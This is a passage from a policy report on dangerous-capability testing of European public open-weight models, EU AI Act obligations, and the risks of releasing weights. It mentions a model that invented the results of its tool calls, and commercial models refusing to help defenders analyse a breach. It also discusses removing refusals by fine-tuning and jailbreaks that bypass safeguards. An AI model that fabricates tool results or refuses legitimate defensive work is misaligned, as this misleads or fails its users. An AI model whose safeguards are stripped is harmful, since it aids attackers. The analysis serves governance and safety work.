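| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.1 | 10.1 | 10.6 |

ALLaM refused most often and Teuken least often. That matters to a school or ministry choosing a chatbot, but hardly at all to a decision about dangerous capabilities, because anyone can remove ALLaM's refusals and its low score doesn't show that it knows less about weapons than Apertus does.

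EuroLLM's developers seem to have published no safety results for their largest model. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) lists tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, science, mathematics, coding and translation, with multilingual tests in up to 35 languages. None of these tests covers safety, bias or dangerous knowledge. The project is one of the most thorough in showing that its model is useful in languages such as Estonian and Maltese, so it would have the expertise to test safety in them too.

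The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit partly funded by the National Science Foundation, improved its safety reporting between OLMo 2 and Olmo 3. *EvalCards* (2025) criticised the institute's reporting on OLMo 2 for averaging six safety tests into one score, which hid how the model did on each risk, and for including no risk assessment. *Olmo 3* (2025) gives separate results for tests that include one with 37 kinds of jailbreak, a bias test with 4,482 questions, and WMDP.

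OpenEuroLLM has not described a testing method, but its *A series of foundation models for transparent AI in Europe* sets the goal of publishing more test results, including results on AI safety, in all the EU's official languages. The project's first models were due on 31 July 2026, according to *OELLM's Deliverables*. But OpenEuroLLM (2026) reported in March that it still needed more computing power for its final models. If training of the final models has not begun, the project can still filter the training data and plan a worst-case test, both of which would be much harder later.

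EUROPA was at an even earlier stage when the Commission chose it in June 2026. A test plan matters most for this project because its model will be several times the size of any public model in the table above.

The next table compares the three families with detailed technical reports. "Not found" means that no published test or rule was found, though one may exist. A dash marks a point the comparison does not cover.

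| | Apertus 1.0 | Apertus 1.5 | EuroLLM-22B | Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | Yes | Yes | Not found | Yes |
| Bias | Yes | Yes | Not found | Yes |
| Memorised personal data | Partly: copying of books | Not found; developers filtered the data | Not found | – |
| Biological capability | Partly: questions about home-made weapons | Partly: knowledge questions; outside test with no published scores | Not found | Partly: knowledge questions |
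| Cyber capability | Not found | Yes, by outsiders; no published scores | Not found | Partly: knowledge questions |
| Worst-case testing | Partly: jailbroken model | Partly: refusals removed, no harmful training | Not found | – |
| Outside evaluators | Not found | Yes, three | Not found | – |
| Written threshold | Not found | Not found | Not found | – |
| Rule for not releasing | Not found | Yes, in general terms | Not found | – |

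Apertus 1.5 has a rule for not releasing a model but no published threshold, so outsiders can't tell what result would have stopped the release. Xu and colleagues keep the criteria for the manual tests secret because publishing them could help attackers, and they offer the review report on request. Keeping the test questions secret is reasonable, but a lab can publish a threshold without revealing the questions. For example, it could say that it will withhold any model that lets a biology graduate complete a specified share of a secret set of tasks.

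### The argument that public models are too weak to be dangerous

Xu and colleagues defend their choice of tests by arguing that Apertus's limited ability is the main protection against its misuse. They consider tests of biological weapons production important for frontier models but not a primary concern for a medium-sized open one. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, said in EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* that the model "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies".

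The first version's larger model scored 31% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four possible answers, where guessing would give 25%. Llama 3.3, an open-weight model of the same size from December 2024, scored about 60%. The low score was a strong defence of the first version, because a model that can barely answer such questions is unlikely to guide anyone through advanced virology.

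The defence is weaker for version 1.5. The table compares both versions of the larger model with Llama 3.3 70B. The first four Llama scores come from the earlier Apertus report, so small differences mean little.

| Test (% correct) | Apertus 1.0 | Apertus 1.5 | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 69.6 | 77.2 | 87.5 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 30.8 | 52.8 | 60.3 |
| Coding (HumanEval) | 73.0 | 88.6 | 95.8 |
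| Coding (MBPP) | 47.0 | 62.2 | 75.6 |
| Single-step tool use (BFCL) | 58.0 | 70.1 | 71.6 |
| Hazardous knowledge (WMDP) | 54.9 | 56.7 | 57.1 |

Apertus is still behind on every test, but it closed about three quarters of the gap in mathematics in ten months. The gap was smallest on hazardous knowledge, where it had been small to begin with. On WMDP, a test of that knowledge, the smaller Apertus model scored 53.5%, compared with 45.8% for Qwen3.5 9B, a commercial open-weight model of similar size. A public model that is behind in general therefore isn't necessarily behind in dangerous knowledge, although WMDP is too crude a test to support a much stronger conclusion.

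Llama 3.3 is also old by 2026 standards. If Apertus 1.5 was just short of it in July 2026, Apertus was at least 19 months behind good open-weight models. Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were another six to twelve months behind the best closed ones, which would put Apertus about 25 to 31 months behind the best closed models.

A constant lag would only postpone the problem. OpenAI first rated a model High in biology in July 2025 and in cyber in February 2026. A public lab that stayed 25 to 31 months behind would reach High in biology between August 2027 and February 2028, and in cyber between March and September 2028. These dates are very rough, since they assume that dangerous abilities lag as much as general ones and that OpenAI's ratings reflect real ability more than caution. But they fall within the planning period of projects that governments are funding now. Public AI, which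 runs Apertus for users outside Switzerland, expects Apertus 2 in "months, not years".

The lag could also shrink. EuroLLM's developers trained their model partly on answers from stronger open models, including DeepSeek's and Qwen's, and Apertus was trained partly on published examples of other models' reasoning. This lets a public lab benefit from expensive training that others paid for. Its own model would probably stay somewhat behind the models it learned from, but those models keep improving.

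Size alone is a poor guide to when the defence will fail. Apertus improved a great deal between versions without growing, and the main part of its extra training used about a fifth as much energy as the original training. Much of the improvement probably came from better training after the model had learned to predict text. EPFL had attributed the first version's weakness in mathematics and coding partly to its lack of reinforcement learning, in which a model is trained on problems with checkable answers. The developers added reinforcement learning for version 1.5.

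The best available marker is gpt-oss-120b. After fine-tuning, it beat OpenAI's estimate for human experts on some biology questions, so a public lab whose model approaches it in science and coding should run a full worst-case test. OpenAI reached that level with about 120 billion parameters, less than a third of the size planned for EUROPA. EUROPA would be unwise to rely on being less capable than gpt-oss-120b, and a well-trained successor to Apertus might not be able to rely on that either.

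A mistake would also matter more in a widely downloaded model. Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* reports that Apertus passed four million downloads within a year but still had weaknesses on important tasks. Many of those downloads will be automatic or repeated, but the figure suggests that a public model can spread widely even when it is not among the best.

### What better testing would require

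A public lab could afford a serious test of its model's dangerous abilities. In an illustrative budget, six specialists at $150,000 each would cost $900,000 a year. A private set of questions might cost $200,000, since *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) reports that its own questions cost slightly more than that to develop. Computing for harmful fine-tuning would add $1 million, the amount OpenAI assumed an attacker could spend, for a total of $2.1 million. The Apertus 1.5 project received 9 million GPU-hours, worth $27 million at $3 each, so the test would cost about 8% as much as that computing.

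A laboratory trial with novices would add to this, but a developer could reasonably skip it until cheaper tests gave cause for concern.

The lab needs private questions for two reasons. WMDP is public, so a model may have seen the answers in training. Its designers also left out sensitive and export-controlled material and asked about knowledge close to the real hazards instead. Somebody has to write and mark the more sensitive questions in private, and a university may not be well suited to this. More than 100 people at eight institutions contributed to Apertus 1.5, and most of them don't need access to a list of promising routes to a pathogen.

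Staff who handle such material may need security clearances, which take time and may be refused to foreign nationals. A lab that recruits internationally would therefore do better to keep its testing team small and separate from the developers than to try to clear everyone. It also needs a partner with suitable laboratories and biologists who know which steps are hard in practice. The Swiss arrangement is a good model because Spiez Laboratory and the Cyber-Defence Campus were already government bodies working on these threats.

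In countries that have a national AI security institute, the institute could also help public labs test their models. The British and American institutes already test open-weight models. Such an institute could lend a lab its cyber ranges, its private test questions and its scores for rival models, which the lab would need to judge whether its own result was unusual. The same staff could test several public models a year, which would suit Europe, where half a dozen projects might each need a biosecurity team for only a few weeks before a release.

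Such an institute would need early access and more time than OpenAI allowed for METR's suggestions on gpt-oss. Public labs have less commercial pressure to hurry, and Apertus's developers have already shared a model before release. They gave the weights of version 1.5 to 15 organisations a month early, and about 50 engineers and experts from those organisations checked whether the model worked in their software. They found faults that the developers had missed, including one that made the larger model invent the results of its tool calls.

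The lab and the institute should also agree beforehand on what they will publish. A government institute may want to keep its results secret, sometimes with good reason. But if neither the scores nor the threshold is public, taxpayers have to trust the lab's claim that the model was safe to release. The lab could at least publish the number of tasks, how much effort went into making the model dangerous during testing, and how the model's results compared with those of named open models.

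## What the EU AI Act requires

EU law probably did not require EuroLLM's developers to test whether their model could help with weapons or hacking. The AI Act requires such tests only for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", its term for large-scale risk from the most capable models. Models fall into this category mainly because of how much computing was used to train them. Most publicly funded models have stayed below the threshold, though EUROPA may be the first to exceed it.

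The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The European Commission has published non-binding guidelines on how it interprets them. Developers can also sign and follow a voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 to show that they comply.

In July 2026, the EU amended the Act through a law known as the digital omnibus. A mark-up by the law firm Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows few changes to the rules for general-purpose models. The omnibus delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but not those for general-purpose models. It did remove the Commission's power to approve a code of practice and make it valid throughout the EU. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) says that such codes have limited legal effect, so a lab that signs the Code still can't assume that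 it complies with the Act.

### Whether the Act covers a public lab

Public bodies have no general exemption from the Act. Article 3 defines a provider as a person, "public authority, agency or other body" that develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name. A ministry that paid a company to build a model and published it under the ministry's name would therefore be the provider. For a consortium, the provider is usually the coordinator, which would be Domyn in EUROPA's case.

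The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a language model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations. The Commission first proposed a lower threshold, but raised it because the smallest models on its list of examples were research projects by academic groups and non-profits, which it did not think the Act should cover. Training for both sizes of Apertus was well above the final threshold.

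It is less clear whether a non-profit that gives a model away has placed it on the market. A free download can count, but only if the lab supplies the model "in the course of a commercial activity". Under the Commission's Blue Guide, a general handbook on EU product rules, non-profits can act commercially, depending on how regularly they supply the product, what it is and what they intend.

On this approach, the Act probably covers Apertus. Its licence permits commercial use, Swisscom offers it to business customers, and its developers release new versions. The case for covering EUROPA is clearer because a company leads it. A university that uploaded a model once so other researchers could check a paper would have a much better argument that the Act did not apply.

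Article 2's two research exclusions are unlikely to help a lab that publishes a model for general use. One covers models that exist "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development", and a model meant for chatbots, translation and public administration has other purposes. The other covers research and testing before a model reaches the market, so it ends on release. Article 2 also exempts much open-source software, but this applies to AI systems, meaning finished products such as chatbots, and not to the models inside them.

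The Act applies to anyone who places a model on the EU market, wherever they are based, so it can apply to the Swiss universities behind Apertus. A provider outside the EU must normally appoint a representative inside it, who keeps the documentation and deals with the Commission. Providers of open-source models don't have to do this unless the model has systemic risk, so Apertus probably needs no representative now, but a larger successor might. A Swiss lab could try to avoid the Act by forbidding use in the EU, but the licence would then no longer be open-source. The Commission would probably struggle to collect a fine from a Swiss university without Switzerland's help.

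The Act would be harder still to enforce against an intergovernmental laboratory like the proposed "CERN for AI". It exempts international organisations only when they use AI systems for certain kinds of police and judicial cooperation, so it seems to cover one that publishes models. But states usually give such organisations immunity from courts and regulators, as CERN's members did. The Act's duties might then apply but be unenforceable, unless the founders wrote them into the laboratory's treaty.

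### The relief for open-source models

Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source providers are exempt from the first two requirements.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists the conditions for the open-source exemption. The licence must let people use, modify and distribute the model, and the provider cannot make money from the model. The weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model must be public. A licence limited to research or non-commercial use does not qualify, though the guidelines allow narrow safety restrictions.

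Apertus probably qualifies, but its requirement that users share an email address leaves some doubt. The developers use the address to announce new versions, and a recital (an explanatory passage) of the Act treats the use of personal data as a kind of payment unless the data is used only to improve the software's security or compatibility. An email about a bug fix would fit that exception better than one advertising new features.

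A fully open project gains little from the relief because it publishes most of the information anyway. The relief could matter more to a cautious lab that gave its weights only to approved researchers, because its licence would no longer be open-source and it would have to produce the extra documents. The safer choice would therefore carry an extra burden, though a small one compared with training a large model.

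Article 53 doesn't require labs to test for dangerous capabilities. The technical documentation must include the results of the provider's evaluations, but open-source providers don't have to produce this documentation. Below the systemic-risk threshold, a public lab could publish a dangerous model and still comply with the article, as long as it had a copyright policy and summarised its training data.

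### How a model comes to have systemic risk

A model has systemic risk under Article 51 if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The European Commission expects this level to change as models improve.

Comparing a model with the most advanced models of the day is a poor way to identify the dangers that capability thresholds are meant to catch, because a model can remain dangerous after better ones appear. If public labs stay about two years behind the best closed models, a public lab could publish a model that OpenAI would rate High in biology but that is still far less capable than the most advanced models.

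The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. This total includes operations used to fine-tune the model and to generate synthetic training data. The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after its main training run begins as part of that model's lifecycle, so the provider can't reset the count by giving a new version a new name.

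A lab must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model has reached or will reach the threshold. The notification must give the estimated number of operations and explain how the lab worked it out. Since developers plan their computing in advance, the guidelines expect them to estimate the total before the main training run and monitor it afterwards. A public lab usually has to plan its computing to win a grant, so it may have to notify the Commission long before the model exists.

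The lab can argue in its notification that the model is not among the most advanced. It has to provide evidence, such as benchmark results or forecasts of them, and the Commission strongly advises it to describe the model's size, data and training methods too. It can't argue that its safeguards remove the risk, because the Commission regards safeguards as a way of meeting the duties. The duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. They end if the Commission agrees, but the lab must notify it again if the facts change substantially.

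A public lab could often argue successfully that its model is not among the most advanced. This would be true of a successor to Apertus that was trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations but remained far behind the best closed models. The Commission might then free its developers from the duty to test for biological and cyber dangers, even though nobody had shown that the model was safe.

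The Commission can also designate a model below the line, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific advisory panel. The criteria include the model's size, training data, abilities and number of users. This power can make up for the weaknesses of the compute line only if the Commission learns of a dangerous ability before the release, because a later designation would come too late to keep the weights private. A lab below the line has no duty to look for such abilities.

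### Why compute is a poor measure of danger

The usual estimate of the compute needed to train a language model is:

operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

The model uses about two operations per parameter to process a token, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. The formula counts only the parameters used for each token, which is all of them in a dense model but only a small part in a mixture-of-experts model. The table applies the formula to Apertus and to two possible designs for a model with 400 billion parameters, roughly the minimum size for EUROPA.

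| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Operations | Above 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Dense model, 400 billion parameters | 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| Mixture-of-experts model, 400 billion parameters | 40 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | No |

The two larger models have the same number of weights and were trained on the same text, but the dense model is far above the threshold and the mixture-of-experts model is far below it. A dense model of this size would cross the threshold after about 4.2 trillion tokens, and the mixture-of-experts model only after about 42 trillion. The dense model would probably be more capable, but hardly by enough to justify requiring only its developers to test for weapons capabilities. EUROPA's developers may therefore determine whether the presumption applies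 to them by choosing a design for reasons unrelated to safety.

Apertus is closer to the Act's compute threshold than its modest abilities suggest. If the main part of the extra training for version 1.5 increased compute by about a fifth, as it did energy use, the total is now around 7.6 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations, about three quarters of the threshold.

A lab can also estimate its compute from its GPU-hours. A processor that can do 10¹⁵ operations per second and achieves 40% of that in training would need about 7 million GPU-hours to reach 10²⁵ operations. OpenEuroLLM received more than 10 million GPU-hours, which could be enough if the project spent them all on one model, although some of its processors may be slower. If the reported figure for EFAI is right, it could pass 10²⁵ operations in less than a month.

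Models trained with the same compute can differ greatly in ability. Meta trained Llama 3.3 70B on roughly as many tokens as Apertus, so their estimated training compute is about the same. But in EPFL's tests, Llama answered about twice as many mathematics questions correctly as the first version of Apertus.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is a more worrying example because of its biology scores after fine-tuning. OpenAI reported that training it took 2.1 million GPU-hours. Under the assumptions above, that is about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than half the figure for Apertus. The true total may be higher if OpenAI used other models to generate training data. Even so, this model, the best available warning sign for a public lab, could be well below the legal compute threshold.

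Training compute also doesn't measure what data a model was trained on. The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered and unfiltered data took nearly the same compute but differed greatly in their knowledge of dangerous biology. The total also excludes the compute used to run a model.

The Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for a model's generality and capabilities. Compute still seems a reasonable choice for a rule that has to apply before training, when there is no model to test. A lab whose model is above the compute threshold has good reason to plan serious tests, but a model's being below the threshold is weak evidence that tests are unnecessary.

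### What a lab above the line must do

Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk, and open-source models have no exemption from them. The provider must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including deliberate attempts to make it behave dangerously
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models
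- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks

Evaluation before release works about equally well for open and closed models. The other duties suit a hosted model better, because a lab that has published its weights may never hear of a serious incident and can't add safeguards to other people's copies.

The Code's Safety and Security chapter requires a developer that signs the Code to write a framework for dealing with four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control over AI; and harmful manipulation. The developer must define measurable risk tiers, normally in terms of what a model can do, and include at least one that its models have not yet reached. It must then explain which levels of risk it will accept, and leave a margin for error.

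These tiers resemble the thresholds that OpenAI and Google DeepMind already use. Each developer chooses its own tiers, so the Code would require a public lab to write down thresholds but does not specify where to set them. Even that would be a considerable improvement for a lab like the one behind Apertus, which has published no thresholds.

The Code comes close to requiring worst-case testing. Evaluators should try to draw out a model's abilities as effectively as a realistic attacker could, and safeguards should withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, taking into account how the developer plans to release the model. Refusals that anyone can remove for a small sum would therefore barely count as a safeguard in a model with public weights.

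Signatories must also normally bring in independent outside evaluators. They can skip this if the model is similarly safe to or safer than one that has already been through the process, or if they have searched properly and found nobody qualified. Apertus 1.5's developers let three outside organisations test their model without being legally required to, so this requirement should be manageable for a public lab.

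The developer must protect the model's weights against threats such as criminal groups and its own staff until it publishes or deletes them. The Code waives this commitment if a more capable model is already available for download, because thieves would gain little from weights worse than those they can get for free. But a model that is weaker in general could still be better at virology, so a lab should check the dangerous abilities separately before it relaxes its security.

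*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that the Code recognises how hard it is to monitor open weights after release, and so puts more emphasis on safeguards before release, documentation and warnings to people who build on the model. This is sensible because a lab can still control those measures. The Centre for Future Generations, which published the report, also worries that the Act could lead to a two-tier system in which regulators scrutinise closed models but let equally capable open ones through with little oversight. The legal duties are the same for both above the Act's systemic-risk threshold, so the greater danger of a two-tier system is below it, where open-source providers don't have to document their test results.

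A developer that doesn't sign the Code has the same legal duties but must show in some other adequate way that it meets them. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* ask such developers to send the AI Office a report on how they intend to comply. A public lab with few lawyers would probably find it easier to sign.

People who modify a published model seldom take over any of these duties. According to the European Commission, someone who fine-tunes a model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. At $3 per GPU-hour, the million dollars that OpenAI assumed an attacker could spend would buy about 16% of the GPU-hours used to train gpt-oss-120b. Someone could therefore make a model much more dangerous and republish it without becoming a provider. The Commission's choice is defensible, because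 a lower limit would burden thousands of harmless projects without stopping criminals. But it leaves the original lab as the only party legally required to consider such modifications.

### Whether the rules can forbid a release

The Act does not ban the publication of weights, and a lab does not need the Commission's permission to release a model. Open-source models with systemic risk lose the exemptions that other open-source models get, but the Act does not prohibit them, so publishing one is not automatically illegal.

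The duty to mitigate systemic risks could still rule out some releases. If a lab's tests show that its model gives novices substantial help with making a pathogen, and that cheap fine-tuning defeats every safeguard, then a lab that publishes the weights anyway has done almost nothing to reduce the risk. The Commission could reasonably argue that withholding the weights was the only way to comply with Article 55. The lab could answer that mitigating a risk means reducing it, not eliminating it, and that it had warned users and helped hospitals and DNA suppliers prepare. The Commission seems to have the better argument in this extreme case, but only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

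The Code is more explicit. A signatory may release a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise it must take further measures, which can include restricting or withholding the model. A public lab that signed the Code could therefore break its commitments by publishing a model that failed the lab's own standard. This requirement is probably the closest thing in the EU's rules to a ban on dangerous releases, but it would seldom affect a lab with lax standards.

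The EU has been more specific about sexual images. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has prohibited providers from marketing AI systems that foreseeably generate child sexual abuse material, or intimate images of people without their consent, if the systems lack adequate safeguards. The European Union says these safeguards should withstand foreseeable attempts to get round them "without significant technical modification", and any corrections should suit how the provider distributes the system, including open-source release. The Act has no equivalent rule for biological weapons or cyberattacks. Copying this one would not help much, because fine-tuning a model to remove its refusals is arguably a significant technical modification, which the safeguards would not have to withstand.

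### Enforcement after a release

The Commission alone enforces the rules for general-purpose models, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to impose fines. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Apertus came out a month too late to qualify. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published any decision to fine a provider under these rules.

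The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Open release makes evaluation easier, because the Commission can download the model and fine-tune its copy to look for dangerous abilities without the provider's help. For a closed model, it has to ask the provider for access.

The omnibus extended the AI Office's powers over products built on general-purpose models. With some exceptions, the office now supervises an AI system if the same company or group developed both the system and the model. A public lab that ran a chatbot on its own model would usually deal with the AI Office for both the chatbot and the model, while another organisation that built a chatbot on the lab's model would normally deal with a national authority.

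Article 101, which covers general-purpose models, sets the maximum fine at 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The percentage matters only for organisations with a turnover above 500 million euros, so a public lab with no turnover could still be fined up to 15 million euros. The article neither lets member states decide how far to fine public authorities nor sets lower maximum fines for small companies, although the Act does both for breaches involving AI systems.

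At $3 per GPU-hour, a fine of that size would exceed half the value of the computing that the Apertus 1.5 project received. The Commission must keep fines proportionate, so it would probably impose a smaller one. A fine would still be an odd punishment for a public lab, since taxpayers would pay it and the lab might have less money to test its next model.

Under Article 93, the Commission can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems, where withdrawal means stopping further supply and recall means getting the system back or disabling it. A lab could approximate a withdrawal of its weights by deleting the official download and asking other websites to delete their copies, but it could not carry out a recall.

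The Commission could fine the lab for failing to carry out an impossible recall only if the lab had acted intentionally or negligently. Being unable to recall the weights would not seem negligent in itself, but publishing them without adequate tests might well be. The Commission could also treat publishing without those tests as a separate breach of Article 55.

The Commission can therefore do much more before a release than after it, but its legal position before release is less certain. It may already know about a model, because the duty to notify the Commission can start before training. Its power to restrict a model's availability might also allow it to stop a planned release. But the Act defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market, so a lab could argue before release that it is not yet a provider.

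The reporting timetable adds to the problem. The Code requires a signatory to send the AI Office a report on a model's risks by the time of release, and in some cases allows up to 15 more working days if the signatory sends an interim report. This is reasonable for a hosted model, which the signatory can restrict if the office finds a mistake. With open weights, thousands of people could have the model before the office receives the full report. A public lab could avoid this by sending the report a month or two before release and waiting for a reply.

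### The Commission as both funder and enforcer

The Commission chose EUROPA for its competition, supports EuroHPC and helped to launch EFAI. It is also the only body that can enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models against these projects' providers. The Act defines the Commission's enforcement arm, the AI Office, as a function of the Commission rather than a separate agency. If EUROPA's model produced alarming test results, the officials who might have to restrict it would work for the institution that had announced it as a European success.

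The Commission would still have reason to take the danger seriously, because an attack that used a model it had paid for would be a disaster for it. But cancelling a release would certainly embarrass it immediately, whereas an attack might never happen or might be impossible to trace to the model. An institution in this position could easily persuade itself that a doubtful result was good enough.

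Favouritism would also be hard to detect. The Commission could decide not to designate a model, accept a weak argument that it was not among the most advanced, or ask few questions about a report. The Court of Justice can review a fine the Commission imposes, but outsiders would find it much harder to challenge the Commission for not imposing one.

The conflict of interest might help in one respect. EUROPA's developers could escape the systemic-risk duties by showing that their model was not among the most advanced. The Commission ran the competition to get a frontier model, so it might be reluctant to agree that it had funded a less advanced one.

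The Act already offers partial remedies. The scientific panel can alert the AI Office to a dangerous model, and the Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate one. Without a new law, the Commission could promise to use outside experts for every model it funds and to publish their main conclusions before release. The experts could not overrule the Commission, but if it ignored them, it would have to explain why publicly.

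A separate enforcement agency would be a more complete solution. The Act requires the Commission to report by August 2029 on how well enforcement works and whether the EU needs such an agency, but EUROPA's weights could be public well before then.

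## Whether one more release adds risk

A public lab whose model has reached a capability threshold may still want to publish it, arguing that attackers can already get the same help elsewhere. This argument concerns marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond that from existing models and other tools. It is often sound for cyberattacks, where attackers have many alternatives and defenders can use the same tools. It is much weaker for biological weapons. In both areas, the estimated marginal risk depends heavily on what the lab compares its model with.

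### Three comparisons

Commey credits Kapoor and colleagues with arguing that an open model's risk depends on its substitutes. A lab could compare its new model with no AI at all, with the open models people can already download, or with the closed models that attackers can reach despite their safeguards. The table uses invented figures for an attacker's chance of success.

| Attacker and task | No AI | Best existing open model | Closed model within reach | New open model |
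|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology graduate, growing a known pathogen | 2% | 7% | 4% | 10% |
| Criminal group, breaking into a company's network | 2% | 5% | 8% | 6% |

The new model raises the biology graduate's chance of success by 8 percentage points compared with no AI, 6 compared with a closed model and 3 compared with an existing open one. The marginal figure is 3, because someone determined to succeed would use the best tool they could get. The criminal group's chance doesn't improve, since it can already use a better closed model. The release might still lead to more attempts, because the new model may be cheaper and no company can watch what the group does with it.

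The comparison with no AI helps governments track how dangerous AI has become overall, and the companies' thresholds use roughly this kind of baseline. But a lab that used only this comparison would withhold models less capable than ones already public.

Labs can easily misjudge the comparison with closed models, because a closed model may be far more capable than an open one and still give an attacker less. Anthropic reported in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that no tester had found a jailbreak that broadly unlocked the hacking abilities of its model Fable 5. It expected that someone eventually would, and it kept customers' data for 30 days to detect misuse. A public lab should therefore compare its model with what attackers can get out of Fable 5, which benchmark scores don't measure.

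### The argument for release

The usual case for publishing a model near a threshold has four premises:

1. An equally capable open model is available or soon will be.
2. Defenders gain more from the release than attackers do.
3. Open models prevent a few companies from controlling AI.
4. Governments need models that no foreign state can switch off.

There is good evidence that many strong open models are available. CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that in July 2026, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 overtook Fable 5 within a day on a widely watched ranking for front-end coding. But that ranking provides almost no evidence about a model's abilities in virology. A lab needs evidence about the particular danger, which is easier to find for hacking than for biology.

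Attackers must also be able to run the substitute. Commey notes that Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised processors for Kimi K3. A much weaker model that runs on one or two could therefore still add to what an amateur can do.

Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (July 2026) argues that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and that many independent teams will find and fix more flaws. More than 200 companies and organisations signed it, including Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI. The best example is the break-in at Hugging Face, where staff used an open model to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker after commercial models refused.

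It is less clear how much protection defenders get overall. A model can write a patch in minutes, but somebody has to test it, distribute it and persuade people to install it. In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse to sort flaws found with AI and pass them to defenders. Commey points out that the announcement gives no figures on how quickly anyone repairs the flaws. The letter's argument is plausible for cybersecurity, but the letter does not mention biological weapons.

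The signatories also argue that a few closed models would create single points of failure and leave critical technology in the hands of a few providers. This is a serious concern, though many of the signatories have a commercial interest in open models. Nvidia and Dell, for example, sell machines that run these models. One more release probably has a small effect when dozens of open models already exist. But a fully open model adds more than most, because other groups can learn from it how to train their own.

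### The 18-day shutdown of two Anthropic models

The strongest recent evidence for the fourth premise is the US order of 12 June 2026 that led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The company said the technique had exposed only a few minor flaws, which other public models could also find.

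The export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the first the United States had applied to AI models instead of chips, according to *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026). In late June, the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). It withdrew the controls on 30 June, after 18 days (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026), and Fable 5 returned the next day.

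The day after the order, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and advertised it as a model with no borders. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Graylin and Rosenwasser describe both as responses to the order. Training a large model takes longer than a day, so the response was probably in the timing and the advertising.

Many governments were already worried about this kind of dependence. CNAS (2026) had observed in February that countries were building their own AI partly in case the US government restricted access. Its index of such efforts lists 139 government-backed projects in 56 jurisdictions outside the United States and China, according to *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*.

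The order is strong evidence that a foreign government can cut off access to a closed model without warning. It is weaker evidence that a public lab should publish a dangerous model, since a European ministry could run the lab's weights on a guarded server. Countries with no such lab have a better case for publication, but they can already download models that no government can recall, so their main problem is access to future versions. The Centre for Future Generations warns that a Europe that relied uncritically on Chinese open models would exchange one dependency for another. European public models could eventually solve this problem, but in June 2026 Apertus was too far behind Fable 5 to replace it for demanding work.

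The four premises are also hard to reconcile. If an equal open model already exists, a new release adds little for attackers, defenders or governments, because they can all use the existing one. If none exists, both the benefits and the dangers are larger. A lab that measures harm against existing models must therefore measure benefits against them as well. The remaining benefits are mostly things other open models don't provide, such as good Romansh or published training data. These seldom depend on dangerous abilities, so a less capable model could often provide them.

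### The argument against release

When a model finds a flaw in a program, an attacker can exploit it and a defender can repair it. In biology, a model's help favours attackers more. A model that helps a novice grow a known virus gives virologists little, because they already know how. Defence depends on vaccines, protective equipment and the screening of DNA orders, which take months or years to put in place and require many institutions to cooperate. A contagious pathogen can also spread without further effort by the attacker.

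The possible harm from biological attacks is heavy-tailed, which means that a few rare events account for most of the expected damage. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) estimated that open models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make biological weapons would cause about 100,000 deaths a year on average. This estimate is relative to a world in which no such model is open and closed models have good safeguards.

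Greenblatt put the deaths from COVID-19 at around 30 million, and thought open models would raise the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of 0.1 points would cause an average of 30,000 deaths a year. Reaching the full 100,000 deaths a year requires an increase of about 0.33 points, or some pandemics much worse than COVID-19. He also worried that one well-publicised attack could inspire others, as mass shootings seem to.

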